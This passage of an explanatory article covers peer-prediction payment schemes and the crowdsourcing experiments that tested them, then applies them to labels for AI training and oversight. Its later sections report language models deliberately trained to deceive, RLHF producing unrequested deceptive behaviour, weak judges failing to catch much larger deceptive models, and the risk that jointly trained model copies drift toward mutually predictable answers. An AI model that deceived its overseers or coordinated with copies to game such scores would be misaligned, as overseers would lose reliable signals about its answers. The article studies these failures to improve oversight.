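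*Trick or Treat*, a 2014 paper by Gao, Mao and colleagues, reported the first controlled experiment on which equilibrium people choose. Almost 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, played a game about Halloween. In the game, a group of children visits a house of one of two equally likely types. M&M's make up 20 per cent of the candies at one type and 70 per cent at the other, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly gets one candy, and a clown then pays each child according to what they all claim to have received.

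The signal is the candy a player gets, and the report is the candy the player claims to have got. M&M's have a base rate of 45 per cent. A player who gets M&M's puts the chance that another player also got them at 59 per cent, and a player who gets gummy bears puts the chance of a match at 66 per cent. Honesty is therefore the best reply to other honest players, even when players are paid only for agreeing.

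Everyone read an 11-page illustrated tutorial and had to pass a quiz before playing. The tutorial explained that players could claim either candy and that the clown couldn't check. Each player then played 20 or 30 rounds with the same two or three people. Players couldn't talk to one another, but they could see the payment table and a summary of the others' past claims. Each player got a dollar for taking part, plus a bonus equal to her average payment per round.

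The researchers ran about 100 games under each of four payment rules.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all claim the same candy | Games that settled on fixed claims | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, M&M's pay more | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | 46% (all M&M's) | 5% |
| Three players, same prize for either match | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% (all gummy bears) | under 4% |
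| Four players, unanimity not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | under 5% | none |
| Four players, unanimity pays very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

When a match on M&M's paid more than a match on gummy bears, a third of the players claimed M&M's throughout the game, and another third switched to doing so. Only about 15 per cent were honest throughout. When both matches paid the same, many groups settled on claiming gummy bears, the more common candy, and players said in an exit survey that they had done this on purpose.

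The four-player rules removed the reward for unanimity, but few players became honest. Between 16 and 20 per cent of players were honest throughout. When unanimity was not an equilibrium, more than half used a strategy close to claiming at random. These rules were also harder to follow, because they paid the most for agreeing with two of the other three players and much less for agreeing with all three.

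Another 411 people played alone for a fixed 90 cents a round. Two thirds of them were honest throughout.

None of the four rules is the Peer Truth Serum, but the one that paid more for M&M's is very similar. With the base rates as R and the same top prize of $1.50, the Peer Truth Serum would pay $1.50 if everyone claimed M&M's, $1.23 if everyone claimed gummy bears and an average of $0.85 for honesty. (These figures are original calculations.) Both rules pay the most for unanimous agreement on the rarer label, and many players found that equilibrium without talking to one another. This is a serious warning about using the Peer Truth Serum with a fixed R. The implications are less clear for rules that take R from the reports, because unanimity then pays less than honesty. One four-player rule also paid less for unanimity (15 cents) than for honesty and still failed, but players may not have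 understood it.

The stakes also encouraged coordination. Because the bonus was an average over 20 rounds, a single lie among honest players cost between one and two cents. If the whole group switched from honest reports to reporting M&M's, each player's bonus rose by 59 cents.

The comparison with fixed pay can't isolate the effect of the payment rule, because the people on fixed pay also had no peers, saw nobody else's claims and gained nothing by lying. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, also object that the task took little effort and that the researchers told players only the payoffs, whereas a real payer would want to encourage raters to be honest. Gao and colleagues themselves suggest that peer prediction may be better suited to tasks where honesty takes much more effort than acting strategically.

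### When an honest answer takes work

Radanovic and colleagues tested such a task with students in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university. The students graded one another's programming quizzes, with the correct solutions in front of them, and earned bonus points towards their own course grade. The researchers divided them into three groups:

- One group received all the bonus points just for taking part.
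- One group earned points through plain agreement pay.
- One group earned points through the crowdsourcing version of the Peer Truth Serum, with R taken from the reports.

The groups rotated between the rules over three quizzes. Each time, a tutorial explained the rule and asked a simple question about it. The researchers chose C so that a match on a grade that made up half of the reports earned the same under the Peer Truth Serum as under plain agreement, and a match on a rarer grade earned more.

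For the first two quizzes, each student graded four partial solutions, and the payment rule made no statistically significant difference. The researchers raised the number to ten for the third quiz and compared the students' grades with those of the teaching assistants. Students under the Peer Truth Serum got 6.9 per cent of grades wrong, compared with 10.5 per cent under plain agreement and 12.0 per cent under fixed pay. Ten partial solutions required 25 to 30 grades, so this is roughly two mistakes per student instead of three.

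The evidence is encouraging but weak, because each group had only 14 to 16 students. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the payment rule had no effect, was 0.026 for the comparison with plain agreement and 0.0497 for the comparison with fixed pay. Both are below the usual limit of 0.05, but neither meets the limit of about 0.017 set by a standard correction for making three comparisons. The researchers also changed the workload after finding no effect in two quizzes, and the students in the Peer Truth Serum group in the third quiz may already have been more careful than the others.

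Radanovic and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments in which rewarding agreement helped. Huang and Fu (2013) asked workers to count the nouns in a list of 30 English words. A bonus for agreeing with one randomly chosen peer improved accuracy more than comparing answers with a gold standard did. Shaw and colleagues (2011) tried many reward schemes on a task closer to content moderation, in which workers classified the type of content on a website. Schemes based on agreement performed best. In tasks like these, a careful worker can usually expect others to reach the same answer, so the results don't show that paying for agreement alone would also work when raters judge a comment that offends one reader in ten.

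### Tests with a known bias, a public poll and a few gold labels

The 2014 counting task by Faltings, Pu, Tran and Jurca comes closest to a test with a known base rate. The payer knew beforehand how workers' answers were biased. If an anchor leads 40 per cent of workers to count 50 objects and only 10 per cent to count 60, setting R to that biased distribution makes a match on 60 pay four times as much as a match on 50. According to Radanovic and colleagues, the payment corrected the bias.

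A count has a right answer, so this experiment, unlike one on offensiveness, can directly show that the payment made answers more accurate. But the payer has to know which answers workers are biased towards. If workers were not biased towards 50, the same prizes could push them towards 60.

Garcin and Faltings (2014) used the Peer Truth Serum for opinion polls on Swissnoise, an online platform, and compared it there with a prediction market, where people trade bets on future events. Radanovic and colleagues cite the platform as evidence that the Peer Truth Serum is useful for such polls. This evidence supports using it where many people answer the same question and the payer can publish a running tally, but it is of little help in predicting whether the payments would make a rater read hundreds of separate comments carefully.

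Goel and Faltings (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Trust*, start from a few gold labels and then rely on peers. Their method works like this:

1. The payer estimates the accuracy of a few workers by comparing their answers with gold labels.
2. Other workers answer some of the same questions as those workers. From how their answers overlap, the payer calculates how accurate the new workers are.
3. The new workers' answers then serve to assess more workers, and so on.
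4. Each worker is paid for her own estimated accuracy, whoever her peer is.

For a yes-or-no question, the payment is proportional to the worker's accuracy on true "yes" items plus her accuracy on true "no" items, minus one. Someone who is right on 80 per cent of the true "yes" items and 70 per cent of the true "no" items earns half a unit. Someone who always says "yes" scores 100 and 0 per cent and earns nothing. Someone who swaps the labels loses money, because the gold labels show which is which. In simulations, giving 30 gold questions to five workers was enough to start a chain of payments to 25, then 125, then 625 others.

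In a preliminary study on Mechanical Turk, Goel and Faltings gave workers hard yes-or-no questions about natural language. Under this payment method, workers spent more time on the questions and their average accuracy improved. The main paper reports only the direction of these effects, so readers can't judge from it whether the improvement was worth the extra pay. The method requires each question to have a true answer, so it can't be used unchanged for matters of taste.

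### Telling people that an algorithm detects lies

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted, has had larger trials. For *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Frank, Cebrian and colleagues recruited thousands of people in the United States through Mechanical Turk. In two of the three experiments, participants had a financial incentive to lie, and the researchers knew what an honest crowd's answers would look like.

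In the coin experiment, 3,854 people each flipped a coin five times in private and earned one cent for every head they reported. The researchers told 1,822 of them that an algorithm would measure how truthful they were and that the top third of scorers would get an extra 50 cents. Tails made up 47 per cent of this group's reports, compared with 43 per cent in the control group and the roughly 50 per cent expected from honest reporting. If people lied only by reporting tails as heads, they misreported about 14 per cent of tails in the control group and 6 per cent in the other group.

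In the dice experiment, 3,007 participants each rolled a die five times and earned a cent for each point they reported. Some participants under the Bayesian Truth Serum saw a score beside each possible answer, calculated from earlier responses, while others were only told about the algorithm. Both groups reported significantly more honestly than the control group, although all three still reported too many high rolls. Showing the scores did not significantly change the distribution of reported rolls.

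In the third experiment, 1,904 people chose their own pay, between 10 cents and a dollar, for answering 20 questions about state capitals. Fewer people asked for the full dollar under the Bayesian Truth Serum. But the honest answers were unknown, so the change could reflect either greater honesty or caution about looking greedy.

Frank and colleagues also raised the control groups' pay to match the expected bonus and found that this didn't make people more honest. They acknowledge that the threat of an algorithm may explain the improvement in the groups that didn't see the scores, and that "the threat of an angry god" might have worked too.

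The threat seems the better explanation for the coin experiment, because the scoring rule gives a rational participant no reason to be honest about a coin. Her own flip is no evidence of how other people's coins landed, so the score she expects from either report doesn't depend on what she saw. The rule could reward honesty only if people wrongly treated their own flips as evidence about everyone else's. People who reported more heads did predict more heads from others, which could be a sign of this mistake, but people who lie may also expect others to lie.

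The bonus was large enough that even a vague belief that honesty helped could make it worthwhile to be honest. Reporting every tail as a head gained a rater only 2.5 cents on average, so anyone who thought honesty raised her chance of winning the 50-cent bonus by more than five percentage points would expect to earn more by being honest.

The Bayesian Truth Serum has also been tried on people who had a reason to lie. Gao and colleagues cite a 2012 survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec that asked psychologists anonymously about their own questionable research practices. More psychologists admitted to them under the Bayesian Truth Serum than in a control group. This suggests greater honesty, since few people would falsely confess, but nobody could check the answers.

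### Gold labels as a benchmark

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* reports a 2025 experiment on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for research. Ninety people each chose the safer answer in nine pairs of language-model answers. Two of the pairs were test questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment.

For 45 people, the two test questions were ordinary comparisons with very clear answers. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added sentence telling them which answer to select. The researchers told everyone that the bonus depended on an attention check that looked similar to the other questions. The table shows how accurate people were on the remaining seven comparisons.

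| Type of test question | Passed both tests | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison with a clear answer | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Comparison with an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary comparisons separated careful annotators from careless ones somewhat better than the instructed questions did. But with seven comparisons per person, a difference of 11.1 points is less than one answer, and that advantage over the instructed questions is about a third of an answer. The remaining comparisons also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well either test predicts someone's work on borderline cases.

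Both groups had test questions and a bonus, so the experiment can't show how much the questions or the bonus improved the work. It measured how well a payer can identify good annotators, whereas the peer-grading experiment measured whether payment changed how well people worked. The accuracy of around 90 per cent also can't be used as a target for peer prediction, because the other experiments used different tasks. A direct comparison would give similar people the same items and pay some for passing gold questions and others for agreeing with peers.

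### Why the results disagree

The results differ partly because people had different incentives to lie without peer prediction. In the candy game, people on a fixed fee had no reason to lie, but the payment table gave the other players a reason to. In the coin and dice experiments, people in the control groups already earned more by lying, so any deterrent could help. A rater on a flat fee differs from both groups because she saves time by skipping the reading.

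The candy game tested whether people report what they have seen, but not whether payment makes them make the effort to look, because the candy was already on the screen. The peer-grading experiment did test this, and found a difference between the rules only when students had more to grade. The longer work may have tempted students on the other rules to be careless. But having more grades per student also made the error rates less noisy, so a real difference would have been easier to detect.

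Understanding the payments didn't make people more honest. The candy players had passed a quiz on the game, and many used what they knew to coordinate. Participants in the coin experiment didn't know how the researchers calculated their scores, yet they became more honest. If a payer kept the rule vague and made false claims about detecting lies, experienced raters would probably compare their earnings and notice. The peer-grading tutorial suggests that a payer can explain the Peer Truth Serum without losing accuracy, although the students had little to gain by all giving the same grade.

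The candy players could also learn from repetition. When M&M's paid more, the share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8 to about 46 per cent over 20 rounds with the same people. A labelling website can make such learning harder by hiding peers' reports and pairing each rater with a different person on each item. That may not be enough, since a third of the players followed the M&M's strategy before they had seen anyone else's claims. They seem to have got the idea from the payment table alone. Raters who learn that a match pays 10 for "offensive" and 1.11 for "not offensive" could easily think of it too.

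The candy game can't show how much dividing by the base rate helps with rare labels. Its base rates are 45 and 55 per cent, so the Peer Truth Serum's two prizes differ by only about a fifth, and honesty is the best reply even under plain agreement pay. A test with a base rate of 10 per cent could be fairly cheap because the predicted difference is large. In 1,000 labels, honest raters would flag about 100 comments, while raters who followed their incentives under plain agreement pay would flag none. The researchers would also need a supervised panel to label the same comments honestly, to check that the raters had flagged the right ones.

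## What this means for training and oversight data

AI developers buy labels to train models, so a careless rater's mistakes affect how those models rate millions of items that no person will ever read. The damage depends on the kind of label and how the developer uses it.

### From a label to a trained model

A safety classifier trained on labelled comments or chatbot answers learns to reproduce what raters reported, including the habits of raters who didn't read.

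A rater who always answers "not offensive" gives the same label as an honest reader would on 90 per cent of comments. Her labels are useless for training, because a classifier can't learn what offends people without examples of offensive comments. Suppose that honest readers label half of 10,000 comments and people who don't read them label the other half.

| What the non-readers do | Labels an honest reader would have given | "Offensive" labels in the set | Share of those that are false |
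|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "not offensive" | 95% | 500 | 0% |
| Flag one comment in ten at random | 91% | 1,000 | 45% |

Both sets look accurate overall, but the first has only half the expected number of "offensive" labels, so a well-fitted classifier will halve every score. A comment that offends 60 per cent of readers will score 0.30, and no comment can score above 0.50. A developer who knows the base rate would notice the shortfall and could double the scores. The second set has exactly the right share of "offensive" labels, so the base rate wouldn't help the developer discover that nearly half of them are false. Testing the classifier on labels from the same raters won't reveal the problem either, since even a program that never flags anything agrees with 95 per cent of the labels in the first set.

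For a chatbot, developers often collect preferences instead. Each record consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the answer the annotator preferred. *How Humans Help LLMs* describes two common ways to use these records. The developer can fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Or the developer can train the chatbot directly on the pairs, which is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

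A reward model usually turns its numbers into a predicted preference with the Bradley–Terry formula. If the two answers get r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

A lead of 1 means a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 2 means 88 per cent.

Random clicking does less harm to preference comparisons than to rare labels. If annotators read 80 per cent of the pairs and choose at random for the rest, an answer that 90 per cent of careful people prefer is still chosen 82 per cent of the time. This weakens the preference the reward model learns but doesn't reverse it. A shared shortcut, such as always choosing the longer answer, is worse because it can change which answer is chosen more often.

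*How Humans Help LLMs* cites several papers that put the noise in many preference data sets above 20 per cent. It also cites a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler, in which models trained to summarise texts and hold conversations performed worse when the preference data was noisier. Because training pools many people's labels and often adds machine-generated data, a developer can't trace a poor model back to a careless annotator. Any check on individual annotators therefore has to come before training.

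### Paying for preferences

The order of the two answers is arbitrary, so the developer can shuffle them, which gives each label a base rate of one half. The Peer Truth Serum then pays 2C for any match, so dividing by the base rate adds nothing to plain agreement pay.

The incentive to read carefully depends on how far people agree. If a share p of careful annotators prefers one answer, two of them match with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 0.82 when p is 0.9 but only 0.52 when p is 0.6, while an annotator who flips a coin matches half the time in both cases. If reading a pair takes effort worth five cents, the prize for a match would have to be about 16 cents when p is 0.9 and $2.50 when p is 0.6. Annotators can't tell beforehand which pairs are close, so whether reading is worth the effort depends on the average over the batch. If most of the pairs are close, there may be no reasonable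 prize that makes it worthwhile.

The base rate is near one half only for the position of an answer. If careful people choose the longer answer 65 per cent of the time, an annotator who always chooses it earns 1.3C without reading either answer. An existing reward model could remove this advantage by supplying a base rate for each pair, as a classifier's score can for each comment. If the model predicts that 65 per cent will prefer the longer answer, an annotator who always chooses it earns C.

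This would also pay more for the labels the developer most needs. When the reward model scores one answer 1 point higher than the other, a match on the higher-scored answer pays 1.37C and a match on the lower-scored one pays 3.7C. Two annotators who independently disagree with the reward model therefore earn the larger payment, and the comparisons where this happens are good places to look for the model's mistakes.

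The predictions have to match current annotators' choices, though, and can become outdated as annotators do better work. Suppose the reward model was trained on partly random labels and predicts 82 per cent where careful annotators now divide 90 to 10. An annotator who always chooses the response the model scores higher earns 0.90/0.82 = 1.10C, while one who works honestly earns only 1.04C if nothing else about the pair makes annotators agree. The developer would have to recalibrate the predictions as the labels improved. *How Humans Help LLMs* calibrates open-source preference models to estimate how people divide over each pair, but it uses the estimates to study monitoring, not to set pay.

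### Checking an annotator against herself

*How Humans Help LLMs* models each annotator with one number, η, the share of pairs she labels carefully. Her label on those pairs is a random draw from the population's opinions, and her label on the rest is a coin flip. The company wants to learn η without having a right answer for any pair.

The usual method is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. If a share p of the population and a share pₑ of experts would prefer the first answer, the annotator agrees with the expert with probability

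1/2 + cη/2, where c = 4(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2), averaged over the pairs.

When p and pₑ are both 0.6, c is only 0.04. A perfectly careful annotator agrees with the expert on 52 per cent of pairs, and an annotator who flips a coin agrees on 50 per cent. The company would need to inspect about 2,500 pairs for that difference to reach twice its standard error. Comparing annotators with one another is no easier, because the same formula applies when a careful peer replaces the expert.

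On three of the four preference data sets in the paper, even an ideal test designed with knowledge of how the population divides would need 100 to 500 inspected pairs per annotator to keep its errors reasonably low. The fourth set, where most preferences are clear, needed far fewer. An annotator might label 1,000 pairs a week, so a company that checked annotators weekly would pay experts to redo much of the work.

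The paper proposes showing the annotator some pairs twice instead. If a careful annotator contradicts herself with probability δ/2, her two labels agree with probability 1/2 + (1 − δ)η/2, where η is the fraction of the time she is careful. When δ is 0.02, an annotator who is always careful agrees with herself 99 per cent of the time, however evenly other people are split on the pair. Each expert check provides information c²/(1 − c²η²), and the formula for a repeated pair has 1 − δ in place of c. If c is 0.3 and the annotator is careful 90 per cent of the time, one repeated pair provides about as much information as 45 expert checks.

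This advantage depends heavily on the assumption that careless people answer at random. An annotator who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, and would therefore pass as perfectly careful. So might one who pastes each pair into a language model. Swapping the order of the answers on the second showing catches people who always click the first answer, but not people who follow a rule about the text. Comparing annotators with their peers would catch someone whose rule is unusual, but not a whole group using the same rule. Repeated pairs and peer comparisons therefore work better together than either does alone.

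The paper also compares two ways of tying pay to the checks, a bonus for passing a threshold and pay that rises in proportion to the share of checks passed. For each, it measures how much worse off the company is than if the company could observe η directly. With n checks, this loss shrinks at a rate of 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under proportional pay, and no contract can improve on the 1/n rate. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss to roughly 44 per cent of its former size under the bonus and to a quarter under proportional pay.

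The loss arises because annotators dislike risk and want compensation for being judged by a noisy test. If they cared only about average earnings, proportional pay would eliminate the loss, however many checks were made. The result supports paying out peer-prediction scores directly rather than using them to decide who gets a bonus. But it comes from a mathematical model with assumed costs of effort, so it can't show how real annotators would respond.

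### Training a classifier as if it were a rater

A developer who already has a set of carelessly made labels can't pay anyone to redo them honestly. *Peer Loss Functions* (Liu and Guo, 2020) applies peer prediction after the labels have been collected, treating the classifier as the rater and the noisy labels as its peer's reports.

A classifier normally learns by minimising a loss, a number that is high when its predictions disagree with the labels. Peer loss subtracts a second term. For each training item n, the program picks two other items at random, i and j, and calculates

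loss(prediction for n, label of n) − loss(prediction for i, label of j).

The second part is the deduction for chance agreement from Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, with the sign reversed because training minimises a loss. A classifier that gives every comment the same label scores zero.

Suppose 10 per cent of comments are truly offensive, and raters miss 60 per cent of those and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the others. A perfect classifier matches 85 per cent of the raters' labels, but a useless one that labels every comment "not offensive" matches 87 per cent, so it looks better on agreement alone. If we subtract the agreement expected by chance, the perfect classifier scores 0.054 and the useless one scores 0.

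With correct labels, the perfect classifier would have scored 0.18. The raters' errors multiplied that score by 0.3, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. Liu and Guo prove that the same factor applies to every classifier, so errors of this kind don't change which one scores best. The developer doesn't need to know the error rates, only that they add up to less than one.

Peer loss minimises the sum of the share of offensive comments missed and the share of harmless ones flagged. If 10 per cent of comments are offensive, a classifier that catches them all but flags 20 per cent of harmless comments therefore scores better than one that misses half and flags 1 per cent, although it makes about three times as many mistakes overall. A website might want that, but Liu and Guo's guarantee about total mistakes is almost useless for a class this rare, because it ensures only that the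 error rate is within 80 percentage points of the lowest possible. They offer a version that gives the loss's second term a different weight, but the right weight depends on the error rates, so the developer has to find it by trial on held-out data.

They flipped labels at random in ten standard data sets and trained small neural networks on them. On one set of DNA sequences with 40 per cent of labels flipped, peer loss reached 82 per cent accuracy, compared with 63 per cent for ordinary training and 75 per cent for an older correction that knew the true error rates. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With the same share of labels wrong, peer loss reached 83.8 per cent and ordinary training 82.1 per cent. Peer loss also lost some comparisons badly. On one set, it reached 67 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for a rival method that builds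 on work by Kong and Schoenebeck.

The proof assumes that raters are equally likely to err on every comment with the same true label. This assumption fits artificially flipped labels better than real ones, since raters miss sarcasm and code words far more often than plain insults. Liu and Guo suggest later work on errors that depend on the item, and cite early attempts at it.

### Scoring language models by mutual prediction

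More recent research removes the human labels altogether. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score language models by how well one model's answer helps to predict another's. The models that answer are the participants. A separate model, which can be much smaller, acts as the "expert" and does the predicting:

1. All the participants answer the same question in free text.
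2. The expert estimates the probability of one participant's answer, given the question and some of that participant's earlier answers.
3. The expert makes the estimate again after also reading a second participant's answer.
4. The second participant's score goes up or down by the change in the logarithm of the probability.

The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants. In one of the paper's examples, about a rule of legal evidence, a misleading answer lowers the logarithm from −309.0 to −325.4, so the participant who gave it receives −16.4.

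The score is the natural logarithm of a ratio like the one that sets expected pay under the Peer Truth Serum, Pr(y | x)/Pr(y). Raising the probability from a base rate of 0.10 to 0.40 scores 1.39, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.93 scores 0.03. Because the expert supplies a new base rate for each answer, the method can be used for long explanations, whose base rates nobody could tabulate.

To test the method as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, worse by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers to train it towards high-scoring answers and away from low-scoring ones. The answers in these pairs came from four copies of the original model, one of which was told to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. The 37,079 questions covered 85 subjects, and the researchers used the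 correct answers only to measure the results.

This appears to have recovered a little over half of the lost accuracy, which the paper describes more generously as most of it. On the paper's chart, accuracy started at 50.8 per cent, fell to 34.2 after the longest deceptive training and appears to have climbed back to 43.2. That still beat the result Qiu and colleagues got by asking a model to judge the answers directly, even when that model had 7 billion parameters.

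The researchers also tested whether the scores could tell honest participants from deceptive ones. Direct judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. The peer scores worked best when the size gap was large, including gaps of more than 100 times. The researchers attribute this to weak experts relying more on what they read because they can't work out the answer alone, which increases both the benefit of a helpful answer and the harm of a misleading one.

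But a small expert doesn't make the scores accurate in general. The honest version of a model scored higher than the deceptive version on between 44 and 81 per cent of questions, depending on the pairing of expert and participants. Across topics, the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy.

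The theory assumes that participants and experts share a prior. Qiu and colleagues prove that a large and varied pool can replace this assumption if the differences between members' beliefs are bounded. The proofs cover a participant who deceives alone, not a group. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deception scored higher than honesty once two of the four were deceptive. Results were better with a much smaller expert, but mixed when three of the four deceived. In the training experiment, three of the four participants were honest.

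### A reward for a model is not a wage

In that experiment, the scores only determined which existing answers training would make more likely. They ranked truthful answers above deceptive ones often enough to be useful. But nobody offered the model a payment, so the result doesn't show that payment would lead a rater to answer honestly, as the theory requires. A rater can misunderstand the rule, value her time more than the prize, or leave for another website. How raters respond to money has to be tested on people, so the trials described earlier remain the relevant evidence.

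Training also creates a risk that is smaller with independent raters. The equilibrium guarantee covers only a participant that changes alone. If all the participants are copies of one model and the developer keeps training that model on the scores, every copy changes at once. Training could then move them all, without any communication, towards a pattern that makes their answers easy to predict from one another. Independent raters would have to find the same cue separately or agree on one. A single round of training on stored answers, as in the 8-billion-parameter experiment, makes such a shift unlikely.

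### When everyone believes the same falsehood

Human oversight of AI often means asking people which of two answers is better or safer. Peer prediction can give them a reason to read both answers and say what they think. But if a false answer persuades them all, they will favour it even when they report honestly.

In a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, ordinary training on human feedback produced a model with deceptive behaviour that nobody had asked for. Qiu and colleagues used this model. A developer who rewards whatever convinces raters may get convincing answers, whether or not they are correct.

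Paying for effort can make these cases worse. Suppose every pair contains one true answer and one false one. In four fifths of the pairs, 90 per cent of careful annotators prefer the true answer. In the rest, the false answer is so fluent that only 20 per cent do. The table shows how often labels favour the true answer when annotators read every pair, and when they read half and flip a coin for the others.

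| | Half of the pairs read | All pairs read |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 70% | 90% |
| Fluent falsehoods | 35% | 20% |
| All pairs together | 63% | 76% |

Overall, the labels improve a good deal. But the share that endorses the fluent falsehoods rises from 65 to 80 per cent, because raters who used to label at random now read the answers and can be persuaded by them. A reward model trained on the new labels would favour those falsehoods more strongly than before.

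An annotator who sees through such an answer also has a reason to give the wrong label. If she knows that the answer fools 80 per cent of her peers, plain agreement pay gives her a 0.2 chance of a match if she labels truthfully and a 0.8 chance if she doesn't. Using a base rate for each pair removes this penalty, because both labels earn her C on average when the reward model correctly predicts the 80 per cent. But she earns nothing extra for being right unless her discovery makes it more likely that her peer has discovered the same thing.

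Changing the payment formula doesn't fix errors that most annotators share, because the reports would look the same if 80 per cent of annotators were right. Peer loss doesn't fix them either, since it assumes that errors don't depend on the content of an item. Mutual prediction among models has a similar limit, because if all the models have picked up the same false belief, an answer that repeats it may be the best predictor of what the others will write.

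### Peers who know more

However, a developer can make some annotators harder to fool by giving them the source documents, a search tool or an extra half-hour, or can have an expert check a sample. A fluent answer is less likely to mislead these people, and paying the other annotators for agreeing with them can encourage the others to judge more carefully.

A known base rate matters a great deal here. Suppose half of the fluent answers are true and half are false, and the reward model can't tell them apart. Ordinary peers accept 80 per cent of both kinds, while informed peers judge 90 per cent of the answers correctly. An annotator who has spotted a falsehood doesn't know which kind of peer she will get. The table gives her average pay in units of C. These are original calculations, with R set to the actual rate at which the mixed group of peers accepts fluent answers.

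| Share of informed peers | Plain agreement: reject / accept | Base rate for each pair: reject / accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 / 1.60 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.54 / 1.46 | 1.17 / 0.95 |
| 50% | 1.10 / 0.90 | 1.57 / 0.69 |

If raters are paid only for agreeing and a match is worth 2C, honesty pays only when more than 43 per cent of a rater's peers are informed. If the pay is adjusted using the right base rate for each pair, 10 per cent is enough. It then pays an informed rater to reject the answer even though most of her peers will accept it, because she expects more rejections than the base rate implies.

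Paying a rater to look for a falsehood costs much more than paying her to report one she has found. If a search would tell her for certain whether the answer was true, and a tenth of her peers were informed, searching would raise her average pay by 0.11C. If the search took 50 cents' worth of her time, C would have to be about $4.40 to cover it. If all her peers were informed, C would have to be only 63 cents, but the developer would then be paying both raters in every comparison for informed work.

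Qiu and colleagues suggest another way to reward knowledge. Someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess which mistakes others will make, so a well-informed answer can help an expert predict badly informed ones, while the reverse is much harder. In their tests of three Llama models, the largest usually scored above the middle one, and the middle one above the smallest. This works because participants write out their reasoning. A person who only clicks on one of two answers can't show that she knows why the other one is popular.

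All of this depends on the informed peers making different mistakes from the ordinary peers. If their search tool is a language model with the same training data as the model that wrote the answer, it may confirm a false answer, and the payments will then spread that error as efficiently as they would spread the truth. For some answers, such as a long proof or a plan whose effects take years to appear, there may be no affordable peer who knows better.

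Where an expert can find the truth, the developer should use at least some of the expert's checks on randomly chosen pairs, including pairs on which annotators agree. In the example with fluent falsehoods in a fifth of the pairs, the developer could estimate that share to within about four percentage points from 400 such checks. Those checks would uncover only about 80 of the falsehoods, so the developer would have to correct the rest by learning what those 80 have in common.
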